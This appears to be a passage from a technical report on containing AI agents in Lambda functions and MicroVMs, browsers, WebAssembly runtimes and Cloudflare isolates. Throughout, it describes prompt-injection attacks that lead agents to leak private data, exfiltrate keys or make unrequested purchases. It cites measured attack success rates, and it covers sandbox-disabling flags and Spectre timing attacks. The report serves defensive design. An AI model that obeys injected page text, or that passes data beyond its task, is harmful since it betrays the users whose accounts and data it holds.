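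The 15-minute limit has exceptions. Some invocations can run for 90 minutes on Lambda Managed Instances, a version of Lambda that runs in the customer's own account. Durable functions can run a workflow for up to a year by pausing between invocations, but each invocation must still finish within its own limit. The time limit is useful for containment because it stops an agent stuck in a loop. Lambda also caps a function at 1,024 processes and threads, which limits how many a fork bomb can create.

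The CodeBuild list would mislead a developer most about network access. AWS calls a customer's private network a VPC. A function outside a VPC can contact the internet freely. Once the developer connects it to a VPC, it has no internet access until the developer adds a route. The network's rules then limit which addresses and ports it can reach. These rules apply outside the function, so code inside it can't change them unless the function's role permits it.

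AWS makes other controls mandatory. *Lambda isolation technologies* lists a system-call filter, namespaces, control groups, a restricted view of the file system and network rules that block incoming connections. The page mentions software versions from several years ago, so details may have changed. A developer could try to add a stricter system-call filter around the agent's commands, if AWS's filter permits it. AWS's controls don't restrict which of the function's own files the agent can read.

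According to the *Troubleshooting* guide for Puppeteer, a library that controls the Chrome browser, Google's Cloud Run by default withdraws the processor once a function has sent its response. A browser started after that can take one to five minutes to launch. Developers can avoid the delay by keeping the processor on, but any process that an agent left behind would then also run at full speed between requests, so this performance setting also affects containment.

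### A browser without its sandbox

An agent that browses the web from a serverless function loses the sandbox that its browser normally supplies. Such agents often use Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Chromium treats every page as possibly hostile, so it interprets pages in separate processes, called renderers, that have very few rights. An attacker who exploits a bug in a renderer still needs another flaw to open the computer's files or start programs. On Linux, Chromium builds this sandbox largely from user namespaces and a system-call filter.

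If Chrome can't find a usable sandbox, it fails closed, stopping with the error `No usable sandbox!`. The `--no-sandbox` option makes it start without one. Puppeteer's documentation strongly discourages this option and reserves it for people who "absolutely trust" the content they open. An agent that follows links on the open web can't meet that condition.

Developers report needing the `--no-sandbox` option on Lambda. matgrioni, in *Serverless Web Scraping with AWS Lambda and Chrome*, found that Chrome was likely to crash there without it and four other options. Lightrun's *Running with a sandbox* reproduces a question from a user of an early package for running Chromium on Lambda, who wanted the sandbox "for safety when executing foreign code" but whose browser failed to launch without the option. In Lightrun's *Chrome flags required in an Amazon Lambda Docker image*, another developer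 reports still needing the option with the function packaged as a container image.

The README for the early package's successor, by Sparticuz, tells developers to launch Chromium with a preset list of options, `chromium.args`, but doesn't name `--no-sandbox`. The README alone therefore doesn't confirm the practice, and a developer who copies its example could turn off the sandbox without noticing. The other reports are from individuals, and some are old, but they agree with one another and with what one would expect given Lambda's restrictions.

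Two of the reports also include `--single-process`, which runs the renderer inside the main browser process. With `--no-sandbox` alone, a compromised renderer is still separate from the process that manages the browser's cookies and logins, but adding `--single-process` puts the attacker's code inside that process.

The outer microVM still stops some attacks. If a page exploits Chromium and its code then compromises the microVM's kernel, that code can't reach AWS's host or another company's functions unless Firecracker or a layer beneath it also has a flaw.

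The microVM doesn't protect what is inside it, so an attacker's code running there can use the role's keys, read `/tmp` and contact any address the network allows.

Warm starts extend the damage to later requests. Sparticuz's package can unpack Chromium into `/tmp/chromium`, and later requests reuse any copy they find there. Code from a hostile page could replace the file and so control the browser that opens for the next user. Browser profiles, which can hold cookies, may also remain. The README warns that Playwright, another browser-control library, doesn't delete its profile directories between requests on a warm function. To keep `/tmp` from filling up, Sparticuz suggests creating a new directory for each request and deleting it afterwards. This also protects privacy, but only if the deletion succeeds.

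Prompt injection doesn't require a browser bug. A page can contain text that tells the agent to read its keys and put them in a web address, and Chromium's sandbox would not stop the agent from visiting it. Restoring the sandbox would therefore help only against browser exploits, while a narrow role and a restricted network help against both kinds of attack. A sensible design runs the browser in its own function, with almost no permissions and no route to internal systems, and returns page content to an agent loop that runs elsewhere. An attacker who takes over the browser would then find little to steal, though the returned content could still carry an injection.

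### What Lambda MicroVMs give back

Lambda MicroVMs, which AWS (2026) introduced in June, use the same Firecracker technology as functions but give the developer much more control inside the virtual machine.

The developer supplies the application and a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a container. Lambda follows these instructions in a new microVM, starts the application and saves a snapshot of the memory and disk. Each call to `run-microvm` starts a separate machine from that snapshot, with the application already running. A machine can last up to eight hours, including time suspended, and Lambda preserves its memory and disk while it is suspended. A terminated machine can't be restarted.

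This lets the developer avoid the reuse problem. The spreadsheet service can give each customer's session its own MicroVM and terminate it when the session ends, which deletes its files and stops its background processes. During the session, the agent can still keep its installed packages and working files.

Developers can also set privileges. AWS's *MicroVM images* explains that applications start with a standard set of Linux capabilities, and that the developer can add the rest with the `additionalOsCapabilities` setting. Programs can then mount file systems and create network namespaces, which nested sandboxes depend on. Yan Cui, a consultant who specialises in serverless software, reports another engineer's finding that Docker works inside a MicroVM. Chromium should therefore be able to use its own sandbox there, since Puppeteer's instructions for running the browser in Docker add CAP_SYS_ADMIN,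 which this setting can provide. This is an inference, so developers should test it before relying on it.

AWS notes that the added capabilities don't affect the host or other MicroVMs. An ordinary function also has its own kernel, so the same argument seems to apply to it. AWS seems to restrict functions more tightly to add a layer of defence and keep the product simpler, more than out of technical necessity.

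The execution role becomes optional in a MicroVM. According to AWS's *Security and permissions*, a MicroVM without a role can't access other AWS services, so it holds no role keys for an agent to steal. But it also sends no runtime logs to CloudWatch, AWS's logging service. To keep the logs and limit what stolen keys can do, a developer can attach a role that only permits writing logs. An agent that steals those keys could write false entries but could not read customers' files with them.

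Outgoing traffic works much as it does for functions. MicroVMs can reach the public internet by default, and AWS's *Networking* describes how to send their traffic through the developer's VPC instead. The developer chooses the connection when starting the machine and can't change it while the machine runs. Cui reports that AWS blocks outgoing UDP traffic by default, which broke internet address lookups in containers running inside the MicroVM, although a workaround exists.

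### Which duties come back

The developer has to manage privileges again. `additionalOsCapabilities` accepts only the value `ALL`, so a developer who needs one capability for a sandboxing tool has to grant the application all of them. The application should then drop them before it runs the agent's commands, as bubblewrap does. Otherwise, the agent gets far more power over its machine than it would have in a function. That power is confined to the microVM, but the microVM also contains the session's files and any keys.

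AWS releases new versions of the base operating system, but existing images don't receive them until the developer rebuilds. A snapshot preserves memory, including the running kernel, so a flaw like Copy Fail would remain in every machine started from an old image. After notice periods of 60 and then 30 days, an old operating system version can no longer run, and AWS can withdraw a version immediately if it has a critical flaw. By contrast, AWS automatically applies security patches to functions that start from snapshots.

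Snapshots create a problem with secrets that ordinary cold starts don't. If the application generates a random password while Lambda is building the image, every machine started from that image has the same password. One customer's agent could read it and use it against another customer's machine. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) examined this problem years before the product existed, in work on faster function starts. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to generate such values after the machine starts, through a hook, a web address in the application that Lambda calls at a set moment. Secrets in environment variables are also shared between machines, because the developer sets those variables for the whole image. AWS's *Running and using MicroVMs* describes a separate payload for data that belongs to one session, up to 16 KB, which Lambda delivers to each new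 machine.

Incoming connections need rules as well. Each MicroVM has its own web address, and callers need a token that lists the ports they may use. Lambda doesn't check which page they request on a port, so if the hooks share a port with the application, anyone with a token for that port can also call the hooks, including the one that sets up a customer's session. AWS recommends a separate port for hooks in production. It also provides direct shell access for troubleshooting but advises against enabling it on production machines.

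Finally, the developer has to manage the machines. Lambda starts and stops ordinary functions as requests arrive, but Cui notes that with MicroVMs the application has to record which machine belongs to which customer and decide when to remove it. A mistake can undo the benefit of separate sessions, for instance if the service resumes one customer's machine for another. Costs are also harder to limit because a machine can grow to four times its baseline size during heavy use. The developer can set a maximum lifetime and have Lambda suspend idle machines, but Lambda measures idleness by incoming traffic, so it may suspend an agent during a long task that receives no requests.

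### Choosing between them

An agent whose tools are a fixed set of service calls can run well in a function if its role is narrow and its code leaves nothing behind. Once the agent runs commands or code of its own choosing, a MicroVM is a better place to run them because the developer can discard the whole machine after each session. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* suggests combining the two, with functions handling events and calling a MicroVM for untrusted code. The agent loop and its credentials could stay in the function while the commands run in a MicroVM with no role. AWS also documents MicroVMs as the sandbox for Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the loop.

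The table applies the eight controls to both products.

| Control | Lambda function | Lambda MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Fixed by AWS | Settable inside the machine, for example through Docker |
| Dropped privileges | Fixed: an ordinary user, with no way to gain root | Settable: standard capabilities or all of them, which the application can then drop for the agent |
| File limits | Fixed for writing: only `/tmp`. Largely absent for reading within the function | Settable through the image, file permissions and nested sandboxes |
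| Egress control | Settable through a VPC; open to the internet by default | Settable through a VPC at launch; open to the internet by default, reportedly except for UDP |
| Resource limits | Settable for memory, running time and `/tmp`; fixed at 1,024 processes and threads | Settable for baseline size and lifetime, up to eight hours; growth fixed at four times the baseline |
| Credential placement | Settable for the role's permissions; absent for hiding its keys from code in the function | Settable: the role is optional |
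| Per-session reset | Not automatic; settable between users through separate functions or versions | Settable: one machine per session, which the developer terminates |
| Logging | Settable: program output goes to CloudWatch if the role allows it | Settable: needs a role for CloudWatch, and the developer can turn it off |

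## What can a browser restrict, and what can it not?

A browser is also a host, since it runs code from different websites side by side on the user's computer. Some developers run an agent's code inside a web page, where the browser treats it like any other script. Others build an agent that operates the browser, reading pages and clicking buttons on sites where the user is logged in. The browser's rules contain code in a page fairly well but do little to restrain an agent that acts as the user.

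### Running the agent's code inside a page

Suppose the spreadsheet company from the Lambda example runs the model's Python in the customer's browser instead of in its Lambda function. It can do this with Pyodide, a version of the Python interpreter built on WebAssembly. StackBlitz's WebContainers does the same for Node.js, which normally runs JavaScript outside a browser. Each customer's code now runs on that customer's computer, so it can't open a file that another customer left in `/tmp`. But a hidden instruction in a spreadsheet can still lead the model to write Python that sends the data elsewhere or misuses the customer's account.

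The browser's basic defence is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from reading data from any origin other than that of the page it runs in. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. `http://www.example.com` therefore has a different origin from `https://www.example.com`, `http://example.com` and `http://www.example.com:8080`.

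This protects other websites from the company's Python, but not the company's own site. Pyodide lets Python import the page's JavaScript objects, so Python running directly in the page can read what is on the screen, open the site's stored data and send requests to the company's server. The browser attaches the customer's login cookie to those requests.

The developer can separate Pyodide from the outer page by putting it in an iframe, a page embedded in another page, with the `sandbox` attribute. An empty `sandbox` attribute stops the frame from running scripts, submitting forms or opening windows. The developer then restores only the permissions the code needs, here `allow-scripts`. The browser also assigns the frame an origin that matches no other, so the Python can't read the outer page, its cookies or its storage. The outer page sends the spreadsheet in as a message and receives the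 result the same way. If the frame comes from the company's own address, adding `allow-same-origin` as well can undo these restrictions, because the frame's script can then reach the outer page and remove the `sandbox` attribute.

A sandboxed frame can still contact any address. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a site sends with a page, listing where the page may load content from and which servers its scripts may contact. The `connect-src` rule covers requests made by scripts, but a script can also send stolen data in the address of an image. A careful developer therefore starts from `default-src 'none'` and permits only what Pyodide needs. Even then, a script can put data in a web address and send its own frame there. The frame's policy doesn't prevent this, but a `frame-src` rule on the outer page can. `connect-src` has also historically not covered WebRTC, a browser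 feature for direct connections such as video calls.

Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) protects data on other people's servers by letting each server declare which other origins may read its replies. It isn't an egress control, because the browser often sends a request even when the origin isn't allowed and only withholds the reply. An attacker can also set their own server to allow every origin. CORS limits useful agents too, because most websites don't let pages from other origins read their replies. Developers often route such requests through their own server, which also lets them keep keys out of the page and log the traffic.

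### What the page's author cannot set

A page's developer cannot control processes or system calls. WebContainers offers a command line, but the programs it starts run as threads inside the tab, not as operating system processes. A page also cannot tighten or loosen the browser's sandbox around its renderers. Only the browser's maker can fix a security flaw in the browser, and the fix protects only users who install it.

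The company also can't control the user's browser settings or extensions. An extension with permission to read a site can read the company's page, whatever CSP the company sends. The author can run a script in a worker, a background thread that the page can end at any time if the script runs out of control, but can't set a firm limit on how much memory a frame uses.

The company that hosts the page may further limit a developer's options. WebContainers needs two HTTP headers (instructions a server sends along with a page) to isolate its page from other origins. Some services for hosting simple websites don't let customers set headers. Developers using those services can write most of a CSP into the page itself, but not those two headers.

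### Why the same-origin policy gives browser agents little protection

Browser agents come as extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, or as part of a browser, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agent receives each page as text or a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click on a numbered element, and the harness carries it out. The agent is logged in to every site where the user is.

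The same-origin policy restricts scripts but leaves people free to move data between sites. The browser won't stop someone from copying a bank balance into a forum post, and a browser agent has the same freedom. What the agent reads on one site stays in its history when it opens the next. An attacker can then use text on the next site, which can't send a request by itself, to get the agent to paste that data there. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes such an agent as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using someone else's authority.

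Iqbal adds that browsers rely on a person being present. They wait for a click before opening certain windows, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's address so the user can notice a fake. An agent can click and approve requests without noticing that a site is fake. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that injected page text leads browser agents to authorize access not specified in the task.

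Wang and colleagues measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. They built imitation pages with private information, such as bank accounts and email, and others where an attacker might plant instructions. The agent first did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a page with an injected instruction to post the private data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. They tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. It leaked in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private page, when the attacker could only post text on an imitation of Reddit, and in 81% to 100% when the attacker controlled an entire imitation Google Form. A form that asks for information may also make the leak look like part of the task. Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas leaked too, but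 their rates are rough because the researchers ran each combination only three times.

BrowserOS leaked private data even without an attacker. The researchers embedded a private page in another site's page and asked BrowserOS to summarize everything and write the summary into a text box. Every time, it copied private data from the embedded page to the other site. When the two pages were opened one after the other, with no injection, the researchers saw no leaks.

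Other tests had similar results. University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In four, an injection on one page could make the agent read another site's data, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries that label into whatever the agent writes. If the agent tries to enter data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. It cut leaks to zero on the researchers' own benchmark and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%, but it still depends on the user reading the question. The researchers had to modify BrowserOS to build it, and outside developers can't modify Chrome in the same way.

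### What Google can add to Chrome

Google can change Chrome, and *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the restrictions Google planned for its own agent. In this design, each task has a list of "read-only" origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of "read-writable" origins, where it may also click and type. A separate function that never sees web content decides which origins belong on each list. Chrome doesn't pass the model content from embedded frames with unlisted origins. An agent that collects a recipe from one site and fills a cart on another would need to read the first and write to the second, and would have no access to the user's email. As of December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version that tracked the read-writable list.

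Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the agent's actions. The critic receives a description of each proposed action without the page's text, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's request. It also checks moves to new origins, including those that a page starts by itself. Ordinary code restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because an address written by the model could contain private data.

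Chrome asks for the user's approval before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". The site list applies whatever the model decides, but recognising a purchase may depend on a model's judgment.

Iqbal found a gap in the frame check. Many sites load scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, and anything such a script writes into the main page takes on the site's origin. Hiding unrelated frames doesn't hide this content. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of outside companies' elements to the site itself. Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so text in one place can't direct a click somewhere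 else. In tests on 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got through INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got through INTACT's planner produced at most a request for the user's consent. Isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

INTACT runs on an unmodified browser, so a developer can limit an agent without having control over Chrome. But because INTACT's recording code runs alongside the page's scripts, Iqbal has to assume that those scripts don't tamper with it. Building the recording code into the browser would remove the need for that assumption.

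### What an extension developer can build

The developer of an extension controls the code between the model and the browser, so they can build versions of several of Google's controls. For example, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan page content for likely injections and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. On business plans, administrators can limit Claude in Chrome to approved domains. An extension could also keep separate lists of sites to read and sites to act on.

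These controls apply only to the extension's own agent. The extension can't change how Chrome separates sites into processes, and it shares the browser with whatever else the user has installed. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a malicious extension could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents built into Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. A developer that makes its own browser therefore still has to protect its agent from extensions.

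Chrome also restricts how extensions block traffic. Most can block requests only through rules they give the browser in advance. To evaluate each request as it happens, an extension generally has to use Chrome's debugging interface or be installed by an administrator. An organization that manages its employees' browsers can install an extension this way and ban others, but a developer who publishes to the general public can't do either.

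The simplest protection is to give the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites the task requires, which takes no new software. An injected instruction to read the user's email then leads to a login page. The drawback is that much of these products' appeal comes from using the logins people already have.

### How often injections succeed now

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports a test of injection attacks in 110 web environments. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and chose environments in which the tested model always encounters the attack. A program checked whether each attack worked. Without added safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 10 environments. With auto mode, which combines the probes and the action classifier, no attempt succeeded.

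In July, Anthropic had run a version with 129 environments and ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on and safeguards off, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 29.7% against the more capable Claude Mythos 5, and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. More capable models are therefore not always harder to fool. Auto mode reduced all three rates to 0.08% or less.

The classifier seems to matter more than the probes. With the probes available in November 2025 and no classifier, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic has improved the probes since then, so the comparison is imperfect.

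These are a company's tests of its own products, and the attackers didn't adapt their attacks to the newest model or to auto mode. According to the system card, fixed sets of attacks can give false confidence. In its tests of coding agents without probes, one automated attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts, while a version trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87%. Probes cut the second figure to 12.80%. All the stronger attacker's successes came when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, but users would get that older model too. Outside tests of other products have been less favourable. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting its requests as part of a game.

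### Limiting the agent's web requests with ceLLMate

It is hard to write rules that block a browser agent's action whatever the model decides, because a click at the same position on the screen might open an email or delete it. Blocking the agent from opening a particular site doesn't work well either. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that was kept from going directly to Hacker News searched for the site and clicked on the result.

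ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a server, and blocks those that its policy forbids. It checks requests because almost any action that changes something on a website ends in one. On the code-hosting service GitLab, for instance, a `POST` request to one address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever buttons led to it.

The rules have two parts. An "agent sitemap" translates requests into named actions, such as `ViewCart` or `PlaceOrder`. Policies then allow these actions, deny them, or allow them under a condition, such as a maximum price. Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write both parts, although company administrators or trusted outsiders could also write policies. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model chooses the smallest set of policies that covers it. This model reads only the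 user's task and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, which stays in force until they change it.

The main practical doubt is whether websites will write sitemaps. Meng and colleagues argue that developers already maintain similar files, such as CSP rules. But Iqbal says sites have adopted CSP slowly and incompletely, which makes the precedent less encouraging. For their own tests, Meng and colleagues wrote a GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations. Rashidi adds that every enforcement system in a survey of 39 papers, including ceLLMate, assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policies.

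The evaluation measured policy selection, blocking and speed. On 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, three leading models of the time chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and type of task. They did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a price limit, getting 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks right.

To test blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that did what a fully hijacked agent might do on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing access tokens. The policy allowed only reading and writing issues (reports of bugs and tasks), and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because the result didn't depend on whether a model followed malicious instructions. But every attack needed an action that the policy excluded. An agent allowed to comment on issues could still post a secret in a comment.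 Page navigation took 7% to 15% longer with ceLLMate, which is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

### An agent that may read a shop but not buy

Suppose a user asks an agent to check their Amazon cart and read reviews of the items in it. The table uses three entries from the researchers' partial sitemap for Amazon. Reviews and product pages would need similar entries.

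| Request | Named action | Decision for this task |
|---|---|---|
| `GET` the cart page | `ViewCart` | Allow |
| `POST` to the cart | `UpdateCart` | Refuse |
| `POST` to the final checkout address | `PlaceOrder` | Refuse |

One review contains a hidden instruction to buy the product at once. The agent follows it, goes to the checkout and clicks the order button. Chrome prepares the `POST` request, but ceLLMate identifies it as `PlaceOrder`, which the policy doesn't allow, and blocks it before it reaches Amazon. ceLLMate would also block the request if the agent pressed Enter or triggered it another way.

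The same-origin policy would not have helped, because the review and the checkout can share an origin. In Chrome's design, putting Amazon on the read-only list would stop the purchase, but it would also block every other click or keystroke there, including those needed to search. If Amazon were on the read-writable list, the user would depend on the critic or on the agent pausing before it paid.

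The protection depends on how complete the sitemap is. If a shop also offers one-click buying at an address the sitemap omits, Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate adds no protection there, so the order could go through. ceLLMate also doesn't inspect WebSockets, continuous connections that some sites use for live updates. And the review can still mislead the agent into recommending a bad product, because doing so involves no forbidden request.

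Allowing limited purchases is harder. A rule that permits orders under $50 would also permit two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can count orders and block any after the first. It must also read the order total from the page, and that total may be out of date just after the agent changes a quantity. The researchers slow the agent down so that each change takes effect before the next action.

### The eight controls in a browser

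The developer in the table's middle column writes the page, and the developer in the right-hand column makes an extension.

| Control | Code inside a web page | Agent operating a logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Not applicable to the page's code; the browser's own filter is fixed | Not applicable to clicks and typing; the browser's own filter is fixed |
| Dropped privileges | Settable through the `sandbox` attribute and a separate origin | Settable for the extension's permissions; absent for the user's rights on a site, unless request rules such as ceLLMate's limit them |
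| File limits | Fixed: only files the user selects. Settable for the site's stored data | Fixed for local files, which are normally out of reach; largely absent for files in the user's online accounts |
| Egress control | Settable through CSP, with gaps; open by default | Settable through lists of sites or request rules; open by default |
| Resource limits | Settable for running time, by ending a worker; memory fixed by the browser | Settable for the number of steps the agent takes; memory fixed by the browser |
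| Credential placement | Settable: keys stay on a server, and a sandboxed frame can't read cookies | Settable for passwords; absent for open logins, which the agent can use without seeing a password. The user can supply a separate profile |
| Per-session reset | Settable: reloading a sandboxed frame clears its data | Settable for the agent's history; absent for changes already made on websites |
| Logging | Settable: the outer page can send records to a server, and CSP can report blocked requests | Settable: the extension can record each action |

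## What do WebAssembly and V8 isolates take away and add?

The technologies that let a web page run a customer's Python also work on servers. Several hosting companies run customers' programs in WebAssembly, or in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, instead of giving each customer a container or a virtual machine. Code in these sandboxes can't make system calls, start other programs or open files by itself. It can calculate and call functions that someone outside the sandbox supplies. Whoever writes and chooses those functions therefore decides what an agent's code can do.

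### How a runtime confines a WebAssembly module

A WebAssembly program comes as a module, a file of portable instructions that a runtime translates for the actual processor. The module keeps its data in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. It declares the block's initial size and can later request more in steps of 64 kilobytes, up to a maximum. The module reads or writes a byte by giving its number, and the runtime stops the module if that number is beyond the end of the block. The module therefore can't use these numbers to reach the host program's memory. The runtime keeps the module's instructions outside the block, where the module can't rewrite them.

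A WebAssembly module can call its own functions and the ones it imports. For each import it lists a name and a type, such as a function that takes one number and returns another. The host program, which runs the module, must supply a matching function for every import, or the module won't start. These host functions run outside the sandbox with all the host program's rights. A module without imports can use up memory and processor time, but it can't read a file, check the time or send data anywhere.

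The host program can also cap the module's memory and limit its processor time. Wasmtime, a widely used open-source runtime, can give the module a budget of instructions and stop it when the budget runs out. Unlike a time limit, the budget runs out at the same point however busy the machine is. It doesn't count the work of host functions, which need their own limits.

None of this protects the module from its own bugs. Compiling a C program to WebAssembly doesn't remove its memory bugs. An attacker who exploits one can overwrite the program's data and may be able to call functions that the module imports.

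### How WASI hands out files and connections

Ordinary programs use files, a clock and a network. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of host functions for these, which lets the same module run on different runtimes. The maintainers of each runtime implement the functions, and the developer of the host program decides which files and network addresses a module can reach through them.

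On Linux, a program can request any file by its full path, and the kernel checks whether the user may open it. Under WASI, a module can open only files beneath a directory that the host program has opened and given it a handle to. The runtime refuses paths that lead out of such a directory through `..` or a link. A module that receives no handle can't open any of the host's files, even if the host program runs as root.

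Computer scientists call such a handle a capability, because holding it gives the right to use the directory. Linux uses the same word for the separate powers of the root account.

Network access also depends on what the host program allows. In WASI's first widely used version, the host could open a socket and pass it to the module. Since version 0.2, modules can also request connections themselves. Wasmtime blocks these connections by default, but a developer who builds Wasmtime into a program can check each address and decide whether to allow the connection.

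### One folder and one address

Suppose the spreadsheet company runs the model's code on its own server, in Wasmtime. A customer wants last quarter's sales in euros. The model writes a short program in Rust, which compiles readily to WebAssembly, and the company's host program gives the compiled module access to two things. One is a folder that holds this customer's spreadsheet, available read-only as `/data`. The other is a function, `get_rates`, that takes no arguments. When the module calls it, the host program fetches the day's exchange rates from one fixed address and returns the text.

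| What the module tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read `/data/sales.csv` | The runtime opens the file |
| Change `/data/sales.csv` | The runtime refuses, because the handle permits only reading |
| Open `/data/../other-customer/sales.csv` | The runtime refuses, because the path leads out of the folder |
| Call `get_rates` | The host program fetches the rates and returns them |
| Upload the spreadsheet to another address | The module has no function that can do this |
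| Start a shell | The module has no function that can do this |

A hidden instruction in the spreadsheet may still lead the model to write code that uploads the file, but that code will fail.

The protection depends on how the company defines `get_rates`. If the company supplied a general `fetch` function and checked only the host name, the module could add the customer's figures to the web address, and the rates site would receive them. If the function followed redirects, the rates site could also send the request on to a third address. If the function takes no arguments, the module has almost no way to send data through it.

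A module can also affect systems outside the sandbox through the answer it returns to the agent loop. If the loop has a tool that sends email, text in the answer could cause the model to use it. The sandbox limits only the module, so the company has to restrict the loop's other tools separately.

### Many customers in one process

Cloudflare's serverless product, Workers, uses V8 isolates. An isolate is a separate memory space for one program inside a shared language runtime. Lambda gives every function environment its own microVM, whereas Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of Workers customers can share a single operating system process.

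Cloudflare's *Security model* explains the choice. Cloudflare runs every customer's program in all its locations, some of which have few machines. Each machine must therefore hold thousands of programs, with no more than a couple of megabytes of memory for each. Cloudflare estimates that giving each program its own process could easily multiply the processor time needed by ten.

A Worker, Cloudflare's name for one such program, consists of JavaScript or WebAssembly. It has no shell, child processes or ordinary file system. JavaScript itself has no way to open a file. Node.js adds functions for this, but Cloudflare doesn't give Workers access to the machine's disk. According to Cloudflare's documentation, code can't access a resource unless there is an API for it.

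Cloudflare also restricts the process that holds the isolates, using namespaces and seccomp, the Linux features behind containers. It applies these restrictions after the Workers runtime has loaded but before any customer code has, so it can give the process an empty file system and block every file-related system call. A container engine can't block all file access because it has to start the customer's program from disk. The isolates' process also has no direct network access. It sends outgoing requests to a separate local program, which rejects addresses on Cloudflare's internal network and labels each request with the Worker that made it so that Cloudflare can trace abuse.

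Customers can't change any of these settings, and their separation from one another still depends mostly on V8. Cloudflare engineers Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Cloudflare sells isolates, so this admission deserves more weight than its praise for them. To limit the damage from such a bug, Cloudflare keeps customers it trusts less in different processes from those it trusts more. It also installs V8's security fixes within 24 hours of publication. Speed matters because V8 is open source, so attackers can study each fix as soon as it appears.

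### Spectre and the frozen clock

Two programs in one process can also leak data through the processor. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. In a Spectre attack, a malicious program causes a wrong prediction that makes the processor touch data the program isn't allowed to read. The program then infers the data by timing later operations. Isolates are more exposed than virtual machines because many of the usual defences separate one process or virtual machine from another, and isolates share a process. Virtual machines aren't immune either, and Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) describes no known complete defence for any kind of isolation.

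Cloudflare's main defence is to keep programs from measuring time. In a Worker, `Date.now()` returns the time of the last input or output, so it doesn't advance while the code calculates. Cloudflare also forbids multiple threads, because one thread could act as a clock for another by counting steadily. It accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, since native code could read the processor's own timer. Browser makers can't remove these features without breaking existing websites.

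An attacker can still time a Worker from another computer. Cloudflare therefore watches for programs that behave like Spectre attacks and moves them into their own processes. In *Security model*, Cloudflare says it had been unable to build a remote attack that worked on its live service. Its researchers have since built one. Schwarzl and Pedersen planted a secret token in one of their own Workers and read it from another at up to 12 bits per second, with 99% accuracy. That is 360 times as fast as an earlier attack, which managed 120 bits per hour. The new attack needed no bug in V8. Cloudflare's monitoring missed it partly because the system moved a suspicious program only after its run had ended, and some runs lasted hours.

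Cloudflare has since extended the monitoring to long runs and adopted a V8 feature that removes many raw memory addresses from programs' data. In September 2025 it also began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that blocks access to a region of memory unless the program has the right key. Schwarzl and Pedersen say these changes stop the attack they demonstrated but don't rule out every variant. Processors offer only a limited number of keys, so when a process runs many isolates, some presumably have to share one.

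They found no sign that anyone had used the technique over the previous three years. This is only modestly reassuring, because Cloudflare's monitoring had missed their own attack.

A developer who had written every permission correctly could still have been exposed to this flaw and unable to fix it. But Cloudflare's fix reached every customer without any work on their part, whereas Lambda MicroVM images must be rebuilt to receive a new kernel. WebAssembly runtimes have flaws too. In 2023, Wasmtime's maintainers fixed a compiler error that could let a module read and write outside its linear memory. On a hosted service, the provider installs such updates, but developers who run Wasmtime themselves have to install them.

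### How Cloudflare runs agent-written code

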